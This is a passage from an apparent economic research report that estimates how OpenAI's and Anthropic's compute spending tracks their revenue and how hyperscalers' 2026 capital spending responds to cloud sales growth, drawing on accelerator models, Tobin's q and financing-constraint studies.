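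Compute spending growth rose steadily through the year, from 1.2× to 1.8× a quarter, while revenue growth sped up and then slowed. Anthropic may have been catching up with demand, since its sales more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and the chips to serve those customers arrived later. Anthropic seems to have underestimated how much faster sales would grow than compute spending. According to Quartz, it projected in May that it would spend 56 cents of each dollar of second-quarter revenue on compute. The final figure was 48 cents.

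Much of the third-quarter jump also came from the timing of a single contract. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use two data center clusters, with a discount for about two months while the capacity came online. The full price is $3.75 billion a quarter, or 38% of Anthropic's third-quarter bill. If SpaceX had been ready three months earlier, the elasticity would have been higher in the second quarter and lower in the third, even though Anthropic's response to sales would have been the same.

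Prices also affect the elasticity. Anthropic doesn't say how much extra it paid for the short-term compute that made up half of its third-quarter bill. Suppose it paid 50% more than for long-term compute, and had bought no short-term compute in the second quarter. Then the amount of compute it bought grew by 48%, almost exactly as fast as revenue, and the elasticity falls from 1.5 to 1. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as dedicated data centers open. Its spending could soon grow slowly while its computing power grows quickly.

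Over several years these swings matter less. You traces Anthropic's compute spending from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. The trend is growth of about 4× a year, but the pace is uneven. According to press reports, Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Spending therefore grew 5.8-fold in 2024 but only 2.7-fold in 2025, even though the company's revenue run rate grew ninefold that year.

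The gap is clearest over the longest period for which both figures exist. At the end of 2024, Anthropic had annualized revenue of $1 billion and was spending about $3.6 billion a year on compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. By the third quarter of 2026, annualized revenue had grown 68-fold and compute spending 11-fold, an elasticity of 0.57. If compute spending had grown as fast as revenue, it would have reached about $240 billion a year, six times the actual amount.

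Projecting the 0.57 elasticity forward would be a mistake, because the ratio of compute spending to revenue can't keep falling. It fell from 3.6 to 0.58 over the period, and another fall by the same proportion would leave compute spending at about a tenth of revenue. If the ratio stays at 0.58, compute spending will grow as fast as revenue, and the elasticity will be 1.

### Comparing the two companies

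OpenAI's data alone can't show whether revenue and compute are linked or just happened to grow at the same time. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is a slightly better test, because factors that affect both companies equally, such as cheaper chips or general enthusiasm for AI, can't explain a difference between them. If revenue growth predicts compute growth, the company with faster-growing revenue should also have faster-growing compute.

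It does, but the difference in compute is small. In early 2026, Epoch AI measured each company's revenue growth from the time it first reached $1 billion a year. Anthropic had grown 10× a year and OpenAI 3.4×. You puts growth in compute spending at about 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. The cross-company elasticity of compute spending to revenue is therefore:

(ln 4 − ln 3) ÷ (ln 10 − ln 3.4) = 0.288 ÷ 1.079 = 0.27

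Anthropic's revenue growth factor was 2.9 times OpenAI's, but its compute spending growth factor was only 1.3 times OpenAI's. If compute spending had followed revenue one for one, Anthropic's compute spending would have grown nearly 9× a year.

This estimate is unreliable. A line always fits two data points perfectly, so the fit gives no way to judge the error, and any other difference between OpenAI and Anthropic gets counted as an effect of revenue. Rounding also adds uncertainty. If "4×" could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5 and "3×" anything from 2.5 to 3.5, the elasticity could be anywhere from zero to 0.5.

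The data also cover different periods. OpenAI reached $1 billion a year in revenue in 2023 and Anthropic around the start of 2025, so their revenue growth rates cover different stages of the AI boom. Anthropic's spending trend starts in 2023 and runs to the autumn of 2026, well past the end of the revenue data. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to 7× a year since July 2025. Using that rate instead of 10× raises the elasticity to 0.4.

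The calendar year 2025 allows a cleaner comparison, since run rates and compute estimates exist for both companies at its start and end:

| Growth during 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue run rate | 9× | 3.3× |
| H100-equivalents | 5.7× | 4.5× |
| Compute spending, 2025 total against 2024 total | 2.7× | 2.4× |

These figures give a cross-company elasticity of 0.23 for H100-equivalents and about 0.1 for spending, so the mismatched periods don't seem to explain the low result. But the compute estimates are rough, and Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2024 on spending and the one at the end of 2025 on power. If the errors in the four estimates of H100-equivalents are independent, the 90% range for the elasticity runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the 2025 data are compatible with both no link across companies and a fairly strong one.

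There are good reasons to expect a low number here even if revenue matters a great deal in the long run. Anthropic entered 2025 with compute bills far larger than its sales, so its sales could grow using compute it was already paying for. Investors were funding both companies, and their money can pay for rapid growth in compute at a company whose sales are growing more slowly. Both companies also buy from the same market for chips and data centers, where a company whose sales suddenly jump has to wait for capacity. In Anthropic's third quarter, compute spending finally grew faster than revenue, which fits this account better than the idea that sales don't matter.

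OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025 and took in about $13 billion, a ratio of compute spending to revenue of 1.25. Anthropic's ratio was about 1.5 that year but fell to 0.57 over the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's may not have fallen. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. If its revenue run rate climbed smoothly from $21 billion to $50 billion by the end of September, then stayed flat through December, its revenue for the year would be about $38 billion and the ratio would be 1.3. Applying either company's elasticity to the other would have produced a bad forecast for 2026.

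### OpenAI's flat autumn

The assumption that OpenAI's run rate stayed flat is based on a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. According to the report, the run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's internal expectations, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. The report attributes this at least partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Competition for business customers is also strong.

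Two months is a short time, and run rates are noisy. You and Bye had put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion in August, so the flat stretch followed a jump of up to 25% in about a month. From August to November, the run rate grew at a pace of at most 2.4× a year, still a marked slowdown after tripling in the twelve months to August. OpenAI told Fortune that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising revenue is "scaling rapidly", but it declined to explain how it calculates the overall figure.

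A stall like this helps test the link between revenue and compute, because the two stop growing in parallel. If OpenAI's compute followed its sales within weeks, its compute spending should have flattened in October and November too. OpenAI has published no monthly figures for compute spending or capacity, so nobody outside the company can run the test yet.

Indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI kept spending. Its $50 billion plan for 2026 averages $4.2 billion a month, and there is no report that the company has cut it. In early December, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had previously forecast. Weak sales alone would raise cash burn, which is the money going out minus the money coming in. But the missing sales were worth only about $1 billion a month by November, and cutting compute in step with sales would have offset much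 of the shortfall. The higher forecast is therefore mild evidence against a quick cut in compute.

OpenAI also has enough cash to wait. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would cover almost three years of cash burn at this year's rate. Pressure is more likely to come from investors. OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after it lowered the amount and the valuation it was seeking.

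Stock market investors acted as if slower sales would eventually mean less compute. On the day the news spread, shares of CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12%. Nvidia fell 8%, but its fall is harder to interpret because its chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

If OpenAI publishes its figures for the end of 2026, they will add a fourth row to the company's own series. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by then, 2.6 to 3.2 times as much as a year earlier. If its run rate were still $50 billion, OpenAI would be earning between $8.3 billion and $10 billion per gigawatt. That would be the first fall in a ratio that had stayed close to $10 billion for three years. The elasticity of revenue to gigawatts for 2026 would still be between 0.75 and 0.9, because most of the year's sales growth came before the stall.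 Two flat months would therefore have little effect on a yearly series, and only a longer slump would show whether OpenAI's compute can keep growing without its revenue.

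## Which causes which

OpenAI's compute and sales have grown together so far, and the reason for this affects whether compute would keep growing through a long slump in sales. There are four main explanations, and several could be true at once.

More compute may let a developer sell more, or sales may pay for more compute. A company that expects its sales to grow may also order chips years ahead, so its forecast drives its compute and the sales come later. Or something else, such as a better model or general enthusiasm for AI, may raise both. Enthusiasm can attract funding for chips even at companies that have sold very little.

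These explanations imply different orders of events:

| Explanation | Expected timing | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| More compute allows more sales | Chips arrive, and sales rise within weeks | Customers run into usage limits before the chips arrive |
| Sales pay for compute | Sales rise, and compute follows within months if there is capacity to rent, or years if someone has to build it | Compute growth changes after an unexpected rise or fall in sales |
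| Expected sales lead to early orders | Orders come years ahead, then chips and sales rise at about the same time | A surprise in sales leaves the company with too few chips or too many |
| Better models or investor enthusiasm raise both | A model release or funding round comes first, then sales within weeks and compute within months | Revenue stops helping to predict compute once the forecaster accounts for model quality and funding |

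Cause and effect are easiest to misread when a company orders compute early because it expects sales to grow. Its compute then rises before sales or alongside them, which can make it look as if the added compute caused the sales growth.

### Friar's case and Ord's reply

In January 2026, Friar argued that the supply of compute determined how fast OpenAI's sales grew, largely because more compute makes better models possible, and better models attract more users. Her evidence is the close match between the compute and revenue series. Figures on how many customers OpenAI had to limit or turn away would have been more direct evidence, but she gives none.

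By Friar's own description, sales and expected sales also help determine how much compute OpenAI has. She writes that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance, that it releases the money in stages "against real demand signals", and that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), which Friar wrote in July, lists revenue among the evidence the company uses to make investment decisions.

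The philosopher Toby Ord replied in February 2026 that the match was too good to support her story. His argument starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between the compute used to train a language model and its error in predicting text:

error is proportional to compute^−0.05

With an exponent of 0.05, halving the error takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Tripling compute lowers the error by only 5%. If compute raises revenue by making models better, then a 5% cut in error has to triple revenue, so revenue has to rise with the 20th power of the improvement. Ord thought it would be a fluke if that power exactly cancelled the 0.05. The power would also have had to stay the same while OpenAI changed how it trained its models, gained and lost ground to competitors, and moved from large upfront training costs to costs that rise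 with each customer.

Ord thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He also suggested that OpenAI might set its prices so that revenue grows in step with investment. He doubted that ten times as much compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

This reply is weak because it considers only compute's effect on model quality. Developers also need compute to serve customers. In Scientific American's interview *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy and computing, says that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, a company needs close to 100 times as much compute. Serving twice as many requests with the same model takes about twice as many chips, whatever the scaling law for error. A near one-for-one link between compute and revenue is therefore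 much less surprising than Ord suggests.

But this doesn't show that Friar is right about the direction of causation. A bakery's bread sales rise in proportion to the flour it uses, whether flour or customers are scarce. More flour raises sales only if people are leaving without bread. Ord's doubt about a tenfold jump in compute still applies, because OpenAI would have needed nine new customers for each existing one, all ready to pay its current prices.

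The link between requests and chips also doesn't determine the link between revenue and chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than its 8-bit compute. The figures in Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, imply that each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. If developers used all of that capacity, revenue would have kept pace with compute only if the price per unit of work fell by 44%. Competition pushes prices down as costs fall, but prices and costs don't fall by the same amount each year. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80% and another by 20%, while its most recent software improvements had lowered the cost of serving its models by 20%.

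Research compute, which made up about half of OpenAI's total in 2025, doesn't have to grow with the number of requests. Total compute stays in proportion to sales only if the company keeps dividing its chips between research and serving customers in about the same way.

### Why matching trends prove little

Here is an invented company whose revenue and compute both grow 24-fold in three years:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
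|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1 | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Growth in revenue | | 3× | 4× | 2× |
| Compute | 1 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Growth in compute | | 4× | 2× | 3× |

The correlation between revenue and compute is 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match, because both series rise. Growth factors remove this shared upward trend and leave the variation in growth, where a real link should show. The correlation between the growth factors is −0.5, and compute grew slowest in the year when revenue grew fastest.

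To learn whether faster revenue growth brings faster compute growth, a forecaster needs years of both fast and slow revenue growth. OpenAI's steady tripling provides almost no such variation. Because the figures are rounded, its power capacity could have grown anywhere from 2.2× to 4.3× in 2024 and from 2.8× to 3.5× in 2025, so it isn't clear whether compute growth rose or fell between those years.

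The invented company also shows why lags matter. Its revenue growth in the second and third years, 4× and 2×, is the same as its compute growth one year earlier. A comparison within the same year misses this completely. A better test allows for delay:

compute growth this quarter = a + b × revenue growth last quarter + c × compute growth last quarter + error

Growth here means the logarithm of the growth factor. The term with c accounts for past growth in compute, so b measures what revenue growth adds to a forecast that already includes the trend in compute. If b is clearly above zero, revenue growth helps predict compute growth. Swapping the two quantities tests whether compute growth helps predict revenue growth. Economists call this a Granger test, after Clive Granger.

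A delay of one quarter is probably too short, because a company can rent existing chips within months but may wait years for a new data center. Testing delays of up to a year requires estimating nine numbers: four effects of past revenue growth, four of past compute growth, and the constant a. Anthropic's accounts cover seven quarters, from the start of 2025 to September 2026. That gives six growth rates, of which only two are preceded by a full year of growth rates, and two observations are too few to estimate nine numbers.

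Data from more quarters and more companies would help. With several developers, a researcher could subtract the industry's average growth in each quarter, which would remove the effect of general enthusiasm for AI but not the effect of one company's better model.

Even a long data series could give the wrong answer about causes. If companies order chips because they expect sales to grow, compute growth will predict revenue growth, and the test will seem to show that compute drives sales. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying unexpected events. A flood or a late power connection can delay a data center without changing demand. If the company's sales then fall below plan, compute was limiting them. An unexpected hit product raises demand before the company can order more chips. If its compute then grows faster than planned, sales affect compute.

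### Anthropic's shortage in early 2026

Anthropic had a surprise of this second kind. You and Bye suggest that AI coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the time Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualized sales then more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. By early April, annualized sales were more than triple their level at the end of 2025, while compute spending rose only about 1.4-fold from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

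Claude was soon unavailable more often as Anthropic's servers fell behind demand. Scientific American reports that in late March, heavy users found they were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would reach the limits faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions.

Developers often have to pay for computing capacity before they know how much demand they will have, so a company that orders according to a cautious forecast will run short when sales beat the forecast. Anthropic bought too little compute because it feared buying too much. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw "no hedge on earth" against overbuying, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short, and that he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk.

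Compute spending then caught up, with a lag of roughly one or two quarters. Revenue grew fastest in the first two quarters of the year, and compute spending grew fastest in the third. This is the best evidence so far that sales drive a developer's compute. Anthropic's purchases of short-term compute strengthen that evidence. Rijo puts them at $5 billion in the third quarter, more than the $4.3 billion increase in the quarterly compute bill. A company that had planned for this demand years ahead would have had little reason to pay extra for short-term capacity.

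The episode is only a partial experiment, because the jump in sales also changed what Anthropic and its investors expected. In May, the month of the SpaceX contract, Amodei said that Anthropic could grow 80-fold in 2026, according to a New York Times report that Parekh quotes in *AI*. Anthropic also raised $65 billion that month. Some of the third-quarter compute may therefore have been for customers it expected rather than customers it had. This matters for forecasting because, if sales slow, expectations could stay high for a while and keep compute growing.

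This example also covers only one company. The SpaceX clusters would have existed without Anthropic, so renting them raised Anthropic's compute without immediately adding any to the world's. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, growth in revenue and funding lets OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which left plenty for a company with fast-growing sales to take over from others. The industry as a whole has no one else's compute to take over, so it can respond to higher sales only by building more.

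The shortage almost certainly also held back Anthropic's sales to some extent, since customers who hit a limit can't buy more until it resets. But Anthropic's revenue still grew 2.4-fold in the second quarter. A comparison with OpenAI also counts against the idea that compute mattered most. In April, OpenAI told its investors that "compute is now a product constraint" and that its own lead in capacity was widening, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Kim expected that this lead might bring OpenAI much more revenue than Anthropic. When Anthropic tightened its limits, OpenAI announced that it would double its own.

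OpenAI's revenue run rate roughly doubled from the start of the year to August. Anthropic's rose about sevenfold by the end of July, to $65 billion, despite a shortage of chips. Spare chips let OpenAI accept more customers but didn't create the demand.

Anthropic's third quarter also suggests that a lack of chips was not the main thing holding back sales. Its compute spending grew faster than in any earlier quarter of the year, but revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. The $600 million of price cuts and discounts explains little of the slowdown, since revenue would have grown only 52% without them.

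Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the products instead, because users disliked several new versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, suggests that demand for Anthropic's coding tools may be nearing saturation. In both cases demand would be the limit, and more compute would help only indirectly, by making better models possible. Alternatively, much of the new capacity may have come online too late in the quarter to earn much.

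The four explanations seem to apply to different stages of the same events. A better model started the surge, orders based on a cautious forecast created the shortage, and sales and new funding then paid for more compute. Chip supply limited sales for part of the year, but by the third quarter it probably wasn't the main limit.

### How revenue outgrows compute

Anthropic could more than double its quarterly revenue with much less than double the compute because revenue per unit of compute isn't fixed. Developers bill for much of their output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Revenue per unit of compute is the product of three things:

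revenue ÷ compute = share of compute that serves customers × tokens sold per unit of that compute × average price per token

Anthropic took in $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that second-quarter revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier while compute costs rose 300%, so revenue per dollar of compute grew 3.7-fold in that year.

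Most of the recent gain seems to have come from selling tokens at a higher margin. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference, the part of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers, rose from 38% to over 70% in the first four months of 2026. At a 38% margin, a dollar of inference compute brings in $1.61. At 70%, it brings in $3.33. Applying the two margins to Anthropic's quarterly accounts gives a rough breakdown:

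| | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per dollar of all compute | $0.85 | $2.08 | 2.4× |
| Revenue per dollar of inference compute | $1.61 | $3.33 | 2.1× |
| Share of compute spending that goes to inference | 53% | 62% | 1.2× |

The shift toward inference is the less certain part. If the second-quarter margin was 75%, inference's share of spending didn't rise, and better margins explain the whole gain.

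Much of the growth in developers' capacity to serve customers came from efficiency. Nishball and colleagues report that three software techniques together raised one Nvidia chip's output on a test model from about 1,000 tokens per second to about 14,000. Hardware also improved. Nvidia's GB300 can produce about 17 times as many tokens as an H100 when both run at their best settings, and it costs only about 70% more to own and operate, so the cost per token falls by about 90%. Companies don't get the full benefit across their fleets, because they still run older chips and had already adopted some of the software. But a developer could clearly serve many more customers in 2026 with the same number of chips.

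The evidence on prices is less clear. Anthropic cut the list price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025. Nishball and colleagues write that its average price per token rose anyway because customers moved to Opus from the cheaper Sonnet. But they also describe a steep fall in average prices over the same months, because coding agents mostly reread stored text, for which Anthropic charges much less. Prices rose by less than they could have during the shortage, and Heim notes that developers preferred rationing usage to charging more.

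Rationing can itself raise revenue per chip, because tighter limits on subscribers leave more chips for customers who pay by the token. Those customers cover the cost of each extra request, while a subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month may use more than $20 worth of computing.

A developer can also take chips from its own researchers. Heim cites reports that about 60% of developers' compute went to research and development. A company that cut this share from 60% to 40% could serve 1.5 times as many requests without buying more chips. If it stopped research entirely, it could serve 2.5 times as many. Companies can also move chips between products. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video-generation service, as its coding tool Codex grew to four million weekly users.

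Revenue per megawatt shows how large the combined effect can be. OpenAI has earned about $10 million a year per megawatt since 2023. Anthropic earned about $6.4 million per megawatt at the end of 2025, if OpenAI's estimate of its rival's capacity is right. OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If Anthropic's capacity grew steadily toward the middle of that range, it would have had about 2.4 gigawatts at the end of July and earned about $27 million per megawatt.

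Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* quotes a podcast in which Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure as high as $50 million, against a cost of $10 million to $15 million. Patel seems to count only the capacity that serves customers. If that was 62% of the total, the $27 million becomes $44 million, not far from Patel's figure.

While gains like these last, revenue growth is a weaker guide to compute growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3 to 4× a year, while demand for them is growing about 10×. If both estimates are right, either prices must rise or many requests will go unserved. Higher prices would let revenue outgrow compute for longer.

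A forecast that a developer's revenue will grow tenfold in a year while its compute triples implies that its revenue per unit of compute will grow 3.3-fold. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute grew more than 3.3-fold in the year to June 2026, then fell by 17% in the following quarter.

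## How sales growth turns into capital spending at the large cloud companies

A developer can earn more revenue from each chip for a while, but several more years of growth would require new data centers. Hyperscalers would build most of them, so the link from AI sales to new compute depends on how hyperscalers' capital expenditure, or capex, responds to their sales. Economists have studied how investment responds to sales in other industries for more than a century.

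### Why investment can fall while sales rise

John Maurice Clark (1917), in *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand*, noticed that railroads' orders for new cars depended on how fast traffic was growing rather than on how much traffic there was. In the accelerator model that economists built on this idea, a company needs a fixed amount of capital for each dollar of annual sales. It therefore invests in proportion to the increase in sales, and also replaces what wears out:

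investment = v × (this year's sales − last year's sales) + d × last year's capital

Here v is the capital needed per dollar of sales, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose v is 2 and d is 10%. The last column of the table shows a company that adjusts more slowly, each year closing only half the gap between the capital it has and the capital it needs.

| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Capital needed | Investment, full adjustment | Investment, half adjustment |
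|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 200 | | |
| 1 | 140 | 40% | 280 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 196 | 40% | 392 | 140 | 100 |
| 3 | 235 | 20% | 470 | 118 | 109 |
| 4 | 259 | 10% | 517 | 94 | 101 |
| 5 | 259 | 0% | 517 | 52 | 77 |

In year 3, sales rise 20% but investment falls 16%, because sales grow by 39, down from 56 the year before. By year 5, sales have stopped growing but not fallen, and investment is 63% below its peak. The company has more capital than ever but is adding almost nothing to it.

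Economists developed the half-adjustment version in the 1940s and 1950s. It is more realistic for data centers because they take years to build. In this version, investment peaks a year later and falls more gently because the company is still catching up with earlier growth when sales slow.

Both versions imply that investment and sales grow at the same rate in the long run if sales growth is steady. When sales growth speeds up, investment grows much faster than sales, and when it slows, investment can shrink. Forecasters who apply the growth rate of sales to investment will therefore be wrong when sales growth changes.

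Sales have predicted investment well compared with the alternatives. Peter Clark's *Investment in the 1970s* (1979) compared several models on US data and concluded that output was the main determinant of business investment. Chirinko's survey *Business Fixed Investment Spending* (1993) found that investment responds much more to quantities such as sales than to prices such as interest rates. In 2015, the International Monetary Fund attributed the weak investment that followed the financial crisis mostly to weak demand.

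Most of this evidence covers whole economies, where cause and effect are hard to separate because one company's investment is another company's sales. The studies also cover ordinary growth of a few percent a year, and none includes a year in which investment doubled.

### The hyperscalers' latest quarter

The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. Oracle's quarter ran from June to August. Cloud revenue means revenue from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Alphabet's Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Oracle's cloud infrastructure. Meta doesn't report a cloud business.

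| Company | Growth in total revenue | Growth in cloud revenue | Growth in capex | Capex as a share of revenue, a year earlier | Capex as a share of revenue, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12% | 39% | 118% | 20% | 39% |
| Alphabet | 25% | 103% | 114% | 23% | 40% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 48% | just over 100% | 25% | 43% |
| Meta | 26% | | 80% | 38% | 54% |
| Oracle | 30% | 121% | 235% | 57% | 147% |
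| All five | 19% | | 117% | 25% | 46% |

Capex has outgrown revenue. The five companies' capex was about $233 billion in the quarter, but it would have been about $127 billion if it had grown only as fast as their revenue. The elasticity of capex to total revenue for the year is 4.5, compared with the 1 used in a simple projection.

Some of the growth in total revenue has little to do with AI. Amazon (2026) reported revenue of $201.9 billion, of which only $46 billion came from AWS. Its total revenue growth would have been about four percentage points higher if Prime Day had not moved to the second quarter. Microsoft's earnings release, *FY27 Q1*, shows that sales of Windows and devices fell 22% while Azure grew 48%.

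The capex figures are not perfectly comparable either. Amazon's $78.7 billion, from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft's $39.4 billion covers only cash spending. *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (格隆汇, 2026) puts Microsoft's total capex at $45.2 billion, and Fitzgerald's totals for the four largest spenders imply that this broader figure grew only about 30%. Microsoft relied more on leases in 2025, so the doubling of its cash spending overstates how much its construction has sped up.

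Oracle is the extreme case. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) reports capital spending of $28.5 billion in a quarter when the company's total revenue was $19.3 billion. Capital spending a year earlier was $8.5 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026).

### Testing the accelerator on cloud sales

In the accelerator model, capex should match the increase in sales, counting only sales that need data centers. An elasticity of 4.5 therefore doesn't rule out a tight link between sales and investment.

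Cloud sales growth sped up sharply during the year. S&P Global (2025) calculated that the cloud units of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft grew by an average of 27% in the third quarter of 2025, while the parent companies grew 16%. A similar calculation for a year later, using Microsoft's broader cloud business, gives averages of 57% for the cloud units and 19% for the parents. The next table shows the acceleration in dollars, using the growth rates the companies reported in 2025 for the earlier year.

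| Cloud business | Increase in quarterly revenue, 2024 to 2025 | Increase in quarterly revenue, 2025 to 2026 | Size of the second increase relative to the first | Growth factor of company capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $5.5 billion | $13.0 billion | 2.3× | 2.2× |
| Google Cloud | $3.8 billion | $15.6 billion | 4.1× | 2.1× |
| Azure | $6.4 billion | $10.8 billion | 1.7× | 2.0× |
| Oracle infrastructure | $1.2 billion | $4.1 billion | 3.4× | 3.4× |
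| All four | $16.9 billion | $43.3 billion | 2.6× | 2.3× |

The increase in cloud revenue predicts capex growth much better than total revenue or cloud revenue does. A forecaster who assumed that capex would keep pace with the four companies' total revenue would have predicted growth of 1.2×. Using cloud revenue would have given 1.6×, and using the increase in cloud revenue would have given 2.6×, close to the actual 2.3×. The small overshoot makes sense because part of capex replaces old equipment or pays for warehouses and offices, and that part need not grow as quickly.

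The close match at AWS and Oracle almost certainly overstates how well the model works. The increase in Google Cloud's sales quadrupled while Alphabet's capex only doubled, and Microsoft's result depends on how one counts leases. Data from four companies over a single year can't establish the relationship precisely.

The direction of causation is also uncertain, as it was for the developers. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up" almost as fast. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, likewise said that demand exceeded the available supply. When customers start using every new chip immediately, more capex raises cloud revenue, so the two would move together even if managers ignored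 their own sales figures.

Hyperscalers also invest for the sales they expect, since the chips and buildings they paid for in September will mostly earn money in later quarters. They have unusually good information about those sales because large customers sign contracts years ahead. Microsoft's commercial backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet booked, rose 73% to $677 billion. Oracle's was $664 billion, and the company expects about half of it to become revenue within 36 months, according to 龙's account of its earnings call, *甲骨文电话会*. Much of this backlog depends on AI developers' ability to pay.

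Meta doesn't fit the accelerator even in this forward-looking form, unless we count sales that have barely begun. Its revenue grew by $13.4 billion, only a quarter more than the previous year's increase, yet its capex grew 80%. Meta is building largely for its own AI models. It expects the newest, Muse, to become profitable once Muse's running costs fall more than tenfold and its revenue grows.

The model implies that capex growth could slow sharply in 2027 even if cloud sales keep growing quickly. Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40% in each of the next two years. At a steady 40%, the yearly increase in AWS sales would also grow 40%, which would justify capex growth of about 40%, roughly a third of the latest rate of capex growth. If Google Cloud's growth slowed from 103% to 51%, its sales would rise by the same dollar amount as this year. In this model, Alphabet would then have no reason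 to raise the part of its capex that expands capacity.

### The stock market as a guide

James Tobin proposed in 1969 that investment should follow market value. His ratio, q, divides the market value of a company's assets by the cost of replacing them. If a data center costs $40 billion and adds $60 billion to the company's market value, q for that project is 1.5 and shareholders gain from building it. If q is below 1, they would do better if the company kept the money.

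An advantage of Tobin's q is that share prices should reflect the sales investors expect, including those from products nobody sells yet. Those expected sales could explain Meta's spending. But a forecaster can see only the average value of everything a company owns, while the decision to invest depends on the value of the next data center. Fumio Hayashi showed in 1982 that the two are equal only under strict conditions, such as perfect competition. In most studies, q explains investment poorly.

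Share prices have been a poor predictor of capex at the hyperscalers too. By September 10, Oracle's shares had fallen about 22% in 2026, while the S&P 500 had risen 11%, but Oracle's capex grew the fastest of the five. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on October 29, the day after it reported its results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates during the day put the loss in market value at $480 billion to $511 billion, more than twice the company's capex for the year. Alphabet kept its capex plan for 2026 and still expected a significant increase in 2027.

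After the fall, Alphabet was worth $3.5 trillion, against total assets of about $1 trillion on its books. Much of that value comes from its search business, which weakens the argument that the level of q matters more than the change. The fall suggests that investors valued some of the new spending at less than it cost, but this is not conclusive because Alphabet's growth had also disappointed analysts.

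Within a quarter or two, managers appear to base capital spending on their own view of demand rather than on share prices. Share prices may still matter over a longer period, since they affect how much a company can raise by selling stock.

### When spending passed cash flow

Companies can most easily invest the cash their business already brings in. If outside funding costs more than internal cash, or is unavailable, cash flow should limit capital spending even when demand is strong. This affects the link between AI sales and capital spending because most of the large cloud companies' cash has come from other businesses, such as search and advertising.

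In *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) looked for such limits at 422 US manufacturers, using data from 1970 to 1984. They reasoned that companies paying almost no dividends were probably short of cash. After controlling for q, they found that an extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 46 cents more investment at those companies, compared with 23 cents at companies paying high dividends.

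Kaplan and Zingales (1997), in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, went back to the 49 low-dividend companies and read their annual reports. In 85% of the yearly records, the company could have invested more. The companies with the easiest access to money were the ones whose investment followed cash flow most closely, the opposite of what the earlier interpretation required. One likely reason is that rising cash flow is a sign of better prospects, which lead managers to invest more.

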